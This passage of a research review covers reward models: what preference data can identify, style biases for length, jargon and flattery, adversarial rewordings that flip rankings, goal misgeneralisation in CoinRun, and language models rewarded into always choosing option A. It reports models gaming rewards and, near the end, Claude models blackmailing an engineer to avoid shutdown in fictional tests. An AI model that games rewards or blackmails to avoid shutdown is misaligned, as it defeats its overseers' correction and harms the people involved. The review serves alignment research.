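Their second experiment tests a case where the condition fails, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. In one part of the dataset, people judged answers to ordinary requests by how helpful they were, and in the other, they judged answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies by how harmless they were. The type of prompt therefore always matches the objective that people judged by.

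To break the link, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that each pair also had a verdict on the other objective. They made six training sets of 30,000 examples, in which the prompt type matched the objective between 50% and 100% of the time. All the reward models received the objective as an input, and they came in three designs:

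- The base model received the objective alongside the text and processed both in one network.
- The multihead model first converted the text into a shared internal summary, without using the objective, and then used a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a third network that tried to guess the objective from the summary. Training rewarded summaries that defeated this guess, which was meant to remove traces of the prompt type.

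| Prompt type matches objective in training | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversarial design did best as long as some training examples were mismatched. When 90% of the 30,000 examples matched, leaving about 3,000 mismatched, it was still 3 points more accurate than the base model on mismatched pairs. When every example matched, all three designs fell below 55% accuracy on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model was slightly the worst. Its accuracy on matched pairs was as high as it had been when 90% of the examples matched.

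In the last row, the training data contains no helpfulness judgements on harmful prompts. A model could therefore learn to prefer refusals whenever a prompt looks dangerous, whichever objective it is given, and fit the training labels just as well. More examples of the same kind would not rule this out. A better design helped when the data included exceptions, but it could not make up for their absence.

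The way companies collect choices can produce a milder form of the same problem. Users often judge the answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also like technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, which would be wrong for a patient who asks the same question.

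### What unlimited comparisons can identify

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function remains undetermined even with infinite data. They call two reward functions equivalent for a given kind of data if both would generate the same data. The ambiguity matters only if equivalent functions lead to different decisions. They study an agent that moves step by step through a finite set of states, and they assume that people's choices follow the choice model exactly.

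If people compare all possible stretches of behaviour, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry noise model, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people compare only complete episodes, some reward can still be moved between earlier and later steps without contradicting the data, but this does not change which behaviour is best. Noise-free comparisons determine less because they give only the order of preference. If the reward were a weighted sum of two signals, that order would be enough to determine their relative weight, provided the pairs included conflicts between the signals at every ratio of gain in one to loss in the other.

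Rewards that a developer infers from an expert's actions may not carry over when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. The expert's actions depend only on the average reward of the two outcomes, so rewards of 1 for X and 0 for Y fit them as well as 0 and 1, or 10 and −9. If the action always leads to X in a new environment, its reward could be 1, 0 or 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that for this kind of data, the learned reward can take any value wherever the consequences of an action have changed.

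Comparisons of behaviour avoid this ambiguity because people see which outcome occurred. But they don't determine the rewards for steps that were impossible in the original environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same limit for chatbots, where comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of answers they cover.

These results assume that some reward function generated the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption. They show that a Bradley-Terry fit finds the closest match to people's choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Given enough data, the mix of pairs does not affect the fitted rewards if the model can match all the probabilities, but it does if the model cannot. *Off-Policy Corrected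 Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this problem in chatbot training, where the chatbot's answers drift away from those used to fit the reward model. It proposes refitting the reward model at intervals and giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the new answers.

Pukdee and colleagues also derive what the model learns when winners and losers come from separate sources. Suppose a developer reduces labelling by taking every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. The learned reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong chatbot's probability of producing it to the weak one's.

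In the running example, suppose both chatbots' signals follow bell curves with the same spread and correlation, and the strong chatbot averages one standard deviation higher on each signal. The formula then gives the two signals equal weights. If the strong chatbot's lead in truthfulness is instead twice its lead in the other signal, and the signals are uncorrelated within each chatbot, truthfulness gets twice the weight. In such a dataset, the learned tradeoff depends on how the two chatbots differ, not on how much people value each signal.

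*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that the covariances between the overall preference score and the scores for individual qualities, such as correctness and coherence, have a positive sum, because better answers tend to be better in several ways. This is plausible for a collection like UltraFeedback but not for a set of conflict pairs, so the theory leaves such conflicts out.

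Disagreement about the weights creates a further ambiguity. Someone who likes one highly technical answer will probably like another, so preferences for the two answers are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that in correlated probit, a standard model from economics, choices between two options cannot reveal such correlations, but choices of the best of three options can.

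### Accurate rewards and poor decisions

Finite data add sampling error, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a limit on its size. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known signals, that the signals and weights have a maximum size, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the error in the fitted weights and the data cover every direction, then with probability at least 1 − p,

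d′Σd ≤ C(k + log(1/p)) / (γ²n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and Σ is the average, over the compared pairs, of the products of the signal differences. Σ has the same role here that R had for single answers. The quantity γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger, because people almost always choose a superb answer over a terrible one, so their choice reveals little about the size of the gap.

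The left-hand side has the same form as d′Rd, so at ρ = 0.9 the bound again allows an error in the tradeoff between the two signals to be 4.4 times as large as an error in their combined weight.

Zhu and colleagues then ask how good a decision the fitted reward leads to. They construct a case with four options in which picking the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This cannot happen if the comparisons keep covering every direction at a steady rate, because the fitted weights would then converge on the true ones. The example must therefore involve an option that the comparisons provide almost no information about. Such an option can have the highest fitted reward by chance, and picking the maximum favors options whose rewards are overestimated.

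In the same case, the loss shrinks roughly like 1/√n if the developer uses a pessimistic rule. This rule considers all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the data and judges each way of choosing by its lowest value under any of those weights. Its guarantee still depends on coverage. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the rule subtracts 4.4 times as much from an answer that gains on one signal and loses equally on the other as from one that gains the same amount on both. It can therefore reject a good compromise only because the comparisons contained few like it.

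Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable true score. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues studied how it relates to reward error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) summarises their finding that optimising a policy changes which behaviour occurs, and that regret can then increase even if the learned reward seemed accurate beforehand.

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to high regret. Suppose one answer in 10,000 deserves a score of 0 but gets 5 from the reward model. The model scores all other answers correctly, and the best of them deserves 4.75. The mean squared error is 25/10,000, or 0.0025, so the root mean squared error is only 0.05 points. In a test on random pairs, a misjudged answer would appear in about one pair in 5,000. But a chatbot trained until it fully maximized the reward would write only misjudged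 answers, and its regret would be 4.75. If these answers were ten times rarer, the mean squared error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

The later paper *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in terms of the reward error on the answers used for fitting and a coverage factor, which is large when those answers poorly represent what the optimised chatbot would write. In the calculation above, optimisation makes the faulty answers 10,000 times as common, so the squared error rises from 0.0025 on the original answers to 25 on the chatbot's new ones. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, rather than by how well it predicts scores on the original answers.

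## What reward models reward when style and quality separate

Good answers are often also long, neatly formatted and full of technical terms, so ordinary test pairs may not show whether a reward model is scoring quality or style. Researchers test this by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. They scored the answers with four reward models, built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama and trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority's choice was taken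 as the human preference. The vagueness pairs needed expert judges, so the researchers compared those themselves.

| Feature increased | Reward models preferred that answer | People preferred that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

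The models' preference for structure matches people's, so it isn't an error by this test. The models give length a weight with the wrong sign, since they tend to favour the padded answer while people tend to favour the shorter one. They show almost no preference for or against jargon, which people reject four times out of five, so the models lack a penalty that people apply. Vagueness is harder to classify because the vague answers touched on more topics and gave less detail about each, so the models may overvalue breadth or fail to detect the missing detail.

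The training data partly explain the jargon result. In 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. The figure for structure was 65.5%. Jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, or with a question that calls for it, but in the edited pairs it appeared without either, in answers to simple questions. The models' 47.5% is much closer to the rate in their training data than to the rate at which people chose jargon in the edited pairs.

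Skywork cannot be the full explanation, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better answer directly. These models preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the Skywork reward models did.

The overall rates are more reliable than the verdicts on single pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among the three raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and ⅔ for a split one, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. The reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, but much of that may be noise in the majority vote. The raters were more consistent about jargon, at 77.3%, yet the models disagreed with the majority on more than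 half of those pairs. Two judges choosing independently at the rates in the table would disagree on about 49%, so the models had apparently learned nothing about which uses of jargon people would tolerate.

### What a controlled pair can show that a correlation cannot

Earlier work on length relied mostly on correlations. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, starting from Meta's Llama-7B. They then generated eight answers to each prompt and measured how strongly reward correlated with length. The table's last column converts this correlation into a share of pairs using the arccos formula, assuming a bell curve.

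| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer is longer | Correlation of reward and length | Model scores the longer answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | Prompts asking for good or bad answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

The models appear to favour long answers more than their training labels did, but the two percentages come from different collections of answers. A reward can also correlate strongly with length without giving it any weight. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the true objective of the running example, which gives length no weight. If length correlates at 0.8 with instruction-following, and truthfulness is unrelated to either, the reward correlates with length at 0.76, which is higher than any figure in the table.

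A controlled pair of answers isolates a reward model's weight on length, v₃. If the two answers differ only in length, by δ₃, their rewards differ by v₃δ₃. Correlations between signals don't affect this difference, so the longer answer gets the higher reward exactly when v₃ is positive.

It is difficult to produce two answers that differ in only one feature, because a language model asked to change one feature tends to change others too. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with a feature that should be irrelevant, whether a text starts with a vowel. In its test data, texts that started with a vowel also contained more typos. One of them scored −7.6, and its score rose to −5.6 after a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant. The rewrite had also fixed the typos, which could explain the higher score. When the model rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6,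 so the vowel itself apparently made no difference. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that the model has cleaned up both texts in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs this way.

Across several reward models and datasets, *RATE* gave substantially different estimates from plain comparisons, and it suggests that the length bias reported earlier may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons. The later figure of 60.1% fits a milder version of that conclusion, since it shows a modest preference for length itself, weaker than the 2023 correlations would suggest. That preference is still a mistake, because people tend to prefer the shorter answer when the extra words add nothing.

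In controlled pairs, a preference rate of 89.5% for structure shows that structure tends to raise the reward, but not by how much, since a tiny but consistent bonus for lists would produce the same rate. To measure how much lost truthfulness a list can offset, we would need the reward gap for each change, or pairs in which the neater answer is also the less truthful one.

### Why a small skew can become a large weight

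A reward model can shift weight towards length simply because length is easier to measure than truth, even when the model has access to every signal that matters.

As before, assume that length correlates at 0.8 with instruction-following and that people give length no weight. If the model measures instruction-following exactly, least squares also gives length a weight of zero. If half the variance in that measurement is noise, least squares gives length a weight of 0.44 and the noisy measurement only 0.20. More data of the same kind would not change these weights, because length helps predict people's choices when instruction-following is measured with noise.

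Singhal and colleagues' observations during training are consistent with this. On most pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the models' confident mistakes. Singhal and colleagues then discarded WebGPT pairs until length gave neither answer an advantage. A model trained on the remaining pairs was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 61.5% before. Balancing the Stack data in the same way reduced accuracy from 70% to 61.9% and left almost no correlation between reward and length. The Stack model had evidently learned something besides length, though in both cases part of the drop may come from having fewer pairs.

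### When people really do want length or structure

Some of these learned preferences may be correct. Singhal and colleagues noted that a longer answer may be more informative, in which case rewarding length is reasonable.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict people's choices in the HH-RLHF dataset, first from the text alone and then with four added measurements of the answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the text-only models stayed below 0.74, and the best model with the added measurements reached 0.84. So these simple measurements contain information about people's choices that the models had not extracted from the text. We can't tell from this gain how much of it came from length, or whether people value length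 for its own sake. Toxicity and refusals are also hardly matters of style here, because the dataset is partly about harm.

The defence holds for structure, because people also chose the structured answer in controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining on altered pairs as one remedy, but this slightly reduced the models' agreement with people about structure because it suppressed a preference that people shared. The defence fails for jargon and padding, at least for the short questions in their study. People may well prefer long answers in ordinary data because those answers contain more information, but a model that rewards length instead of content will overrate answers padded with uninformative words.

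People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward model that does the same matches their choices. It also matches the true objective only if people would still endorse those choices on reflection, which we can't determine by counting how often they chose each answer.

Whether longer answers are preferred also depends on the task. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared six preference datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three datasets about helpfulness, but in only 34% to 43% in the three about harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often best. A positive weight on length would therefore suit the helpfulness data but not the harmlessness data.

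### Testing on another dataset's preferences

Le and colleagues used these datasets to test reward models on preferences from another source. Their main subject was weak supervision, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. They trained a small "teacher" on half of a dataset with its original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and they trained a larger "student" on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on the original labels.

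The table shows the results for the helpfulness datasets, with Meta's Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters as teacher and student. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy with the original labels, and the second is with the teacher's labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% / 75.7% | 61.0% / 54.4% | 73.5% / 68.7% |
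| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% / 68.9% | 72.6% / 72.6% | 71.5% / 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% / 70.3% | 64.7% / 62.7% | 77.3% / 76.7% |

A student trained on HelpSteer3 scores 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but only slightly above chance on Anthropic's data. Poor labels explain part of that drop, but a model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also falls, to 61.0% on Anthropic's data, nearly 12 points below a model trained on that data.

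Across all the datasets and both model families that Le and colleagues tested, students trained in the ordinary way were on average 6.4 points less accurate on a new dataset than a large model trained on that dataset's original labels. The researchers attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of dataset and only 1.2 to the teacher's labels, so more accurate labels from the same source would close little of the gap.

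A wrong weight on length probably isn't the main cause in the helpfulness data, because the longer answer wins about equally often in all three datasets. The datasets differ in many other ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. People chose one of two answers for Anthropic's data, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the answers for UltraFeedback.

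The true objective may therefore have changed along with the answers. A model that had learned the exact tradeoffs of HelpSteer3's annotators could still be less accurate on Anthropic's data if Anthropic's raters had different preferences. Le and colleagues describe the shift as compound and do not claim to have isolated its cause. Their results show that accuracy doesn't carry over, but not whether wrong weights caused the drop.

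### Rewording an answer without changing its content

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and tests whether edits meant to preserve the answers' meaning flip the ranking.

The first kind of edit is a paraphrase. A program finds the five places in each answer that most influence the reward, and GPT-4o rewords them. This repeats up to fifteen times, stopping if the ranking flips. The second kind adds a warning to the better answer, such as a remark that it may be misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one. The program tries up to five such pairs. The table shows how often each method succeeded on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

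| Reward model | Initially correct | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not measure how often everyday rewording changes a ranking. Still, flips are easy to find, even in the two Skywork models, which rank near the top of a standard benchmark.

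If the content really is unchanged, its truthfulness and harmlessness are too, so wrong tradeoffs between such signals can't explain a flip in the reward model's preference. The model must be scoring something irrelevant or measuring a relevant signal incorrectly. For the added remarks, an irrelevant signal is the obvious explanation, since an answer's praise of itself raises its score. The explanation is less clear for the paraphrases. In one published example, the paraphrase made a measured reply about drinking noticeably chattier, and some people might care about that.

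*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside the models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, few of which are active for any one text. The aim is for each feature to correspond to something recognisable. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier given these features distinguished pairs flipped by paraphrasing from untouched pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with only 50.9% when given the model's raw internal numbers. The paper concludes that the flips come from "unstable" features, which help predict preferences in training but change too easily.

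That conclusion needs some caution because GPT-4o had rewritten every flipped pair and none of the untouched ones, so the classifier could have been recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the paraphrasing instead, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%. It had probably learned something general about flipped pairs, but also a good deal about GPT-4o's style.

### What benchmark scores leave out

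Standard benchmarks would not reveal most of these problems. RewardBench, the best-known one, and its successor test whether a reward model scores a good answer above worse ones. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the top models agree with the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor. The paper argues that reward models also give different scores to equally good answers, an important weakness that these benchmarks miss. A test that only compares good answers with worse ones cannot detect this. When answers are equally good, style may be the only thing that determines which one scores highest.

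*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models on altered prompts and altered answers. Changes to the style of the answers hurt performance more often, and by a larger amount, than changes to the prompts. The weak points also varied a lot between models, so test results for one model don't reliably predict those for another.

Special-purpose benchmarks can mislead in the opposite direction and make a reward model look worse than it is. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 27 reward models and finds that a higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee less social bias. But its results depended heavily on the format of the test. On a set of moral questions about which outcome is better, five models scored between 42% and 59% when each item was presented as the reply to a fixed yes-or-no question, and between 69% and 79% when the instruction matched the task. The low scores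 were largely due to the unfamiliar format, but could have been mistaken for a problem with the models' values.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Two reward models can also do equally well on a test and still favour different answers. To create such models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

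The 25 models had almost the same accuracy. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

Two reward models can be equally accurate on familiar pairs and still often disagree. If each is right 71% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 41% of pairs. Different picks may also be harmless if several of the 16 answers are nearly tied. Stronger evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who had the other reward models score each model's top pick. Models from the same pretraining run as the picker rated it higher than models from other runs did, and the gap persisted in larger models. So some errors come from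 pretraining, and reward models from the same run share them.

Later work found that reward models can disagree even when they share the same underlying language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) kept a small Gemma model frozen and trained ten scoring layers on it with the same data. The variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14 across answers. Some of this variance may be harmless, because training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of reward for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that fixed this level, which makes their results easier to interpret.

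*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank text written by the model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. The difference remained after accounting for the preference data used.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced such differences in more detail in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Gemma tended to give relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and models built on Llama to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The original language models showed the same contrast before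 they were turned into reward models.

Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so scoring one above the other doesn't depart from what people want. Preference data probably contain few comparisons that bear on the question, so the starting model determines which answer scores higher, much as the software's default determines how a regression splits weight between two identical signals.

If that explanation is right, training on more comparisons should shrink the difference, and to some extent it does. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs from a different collection removed most of the difference. A third family of models, Alibaba's Qwen,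 still differed from both after training on that many pairs.

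## Agents that learn one of two goals that coincided in training

Preference data contain little information about some tradeoffs. In the extreme case, two goals are perfectly correlated and earn the same reward in every training episode. More such episodes cannot favour either goal, so which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias comes from the network's design, the training algorithm and anything the network learned earlier. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

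### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left, and hitting an obstacle ends the level. The only reward comes from the coin, which lies at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level.

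In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small lead may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

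Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. This is surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin and missed it in 41% of the randomized levels would lose at most about 0.8% of its training reward.

The share needed differs from 2% in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals in three maze games. With ordinary training, such levels had to make up about 1% of the total in one game and about 10% in the other two before agents reliably learned the intended goal.

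They also prove that a small share of levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Suppose the reward per level runs from 0 to 1, and a share α of levels separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it happens depends on the inductive bias.

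### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A reward model with the wrong weights gives high scores to answers that people do not want. In CoinRun, however, the reward function is correct, because it rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever the coin is. The agent behaves according to the wrong weights v even though the reward function uses the true weights w.

A developer can tell the two problems apart by scoring the new behaviour with the original reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that unintended behaviour scores well if the reward was misspecified, but badly if the agent learned a different goal from a correct reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the coin agent as its example of the second problem.

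The distinction is less clear when nobody has decided what the reward should be in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward was compatible with both.

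In this failure, usually called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, typically a goal that also earned high reward in training. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or prompting would get it to do the task well.

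An agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order shows the difference between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal. In training, a partner always visited the spheres correctly, so following the partner earned full reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it, even though it could observe the penalties it was incurring, and scored lower than if it had done nothing.

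Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was pursuing a goal, or that it was following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. On a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for a mostly random path. But the researchers constructed these paths as clear examples of each kind, and they say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments.

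### What breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. One of their games rewards agents for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys where keys were plentiful, even though they could use only half of them.

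The same training can produce two different wrong goals in one agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

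Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically which of the two goals agents learn. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then tested which of two new objects each agent went to first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, but the preference depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds.

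They explain such preferences with a model in which training raises the value an agent places on an object's features until it reliably pursues the object. Features that the network learns faster gain more of the value. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. If an agent starts out valuing nothing, the cross shape gets about two thirds of the value of a red cross and the colour gets one third, whereas the usual regression default for identical signals is an even split.

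Earlier training also affects what an agent values. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, the later training mainly increased the value the agent placed on that feature and added little to the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

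The order of training had a smaller effect overall. A version of the model that left out the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model (an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151), while a version that left out the first stage did much worse (0.204). All the agents used one type of network in one kind of maze, so the ranking of features probably would not hold with other networks or mazes.

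Sometimes it may be hard to predict which goal an agent will pursue. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice between them was "often inexplicable".

Training data can also affect which goal a model learns even when no example separates the two. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on prompts that they could answer either by applying a general rule or by memorising the role each token always played. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens memorised the roles and failed when the roles were reversed. Models with a larger vocabulary learned the rule, even when the two methods agreed on every training example. One likely reason is that memorising roles is harder when there are more tokens.

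### Language models that learned to answer A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions in which option A was always correct. They then rewarded models for choosing correctly and tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

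Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. After the same training with shuffled options, it got 67% right. The larger Qwen models stayed accurate, but Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone did not determine which models failed.

To check whether the models had lost their skill at maths, Mishra and colleagues counted how often the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. Another language model acted as judge, and the table gives its counts as a share of all test questions. The last column is for models trained for 200 further steps with shuffled options.

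| Model | Trained with options shuffled | Trained with A always correct | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer. It gave lower rates in the middle column, including 29% for the 1.5B model and 19% for the 3B model. Even so, many of the wrong answers came from models that could still do the maths.

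The training schedule probably favoured the shortcut. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second, they gave the letter before their reasoning. A model that cannot work through a problem before answering will get some questions wrong, but choosing A was always right. Trying to solve the problem therefore earned as much reward as choosing A only if a model could solve every problem. Weaker models earned more reward by choosing A, so inductive bias was not the only thing favouring the shortcut.

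The habit also spread beyond maths. When asked to choose a career, the 1.5B model picked earning money by killing people in 84% of samples if that was option A, but never if it was option B, so it was responding to the option's position rather than favouring violence. After the further training, it still picked the killing option 70% of the time when it was option A. This result comes from one prompt and one model, but it shows that training can reduce a habit on the original task without removing it elsewhere.

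### Good behaviour in unlike situations

Developers face a less controlled version of the problem when they train a model to behave well. If all the training examples look alike, "behave ethically" and "refuse in situations like these" fit them equally well.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well only lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

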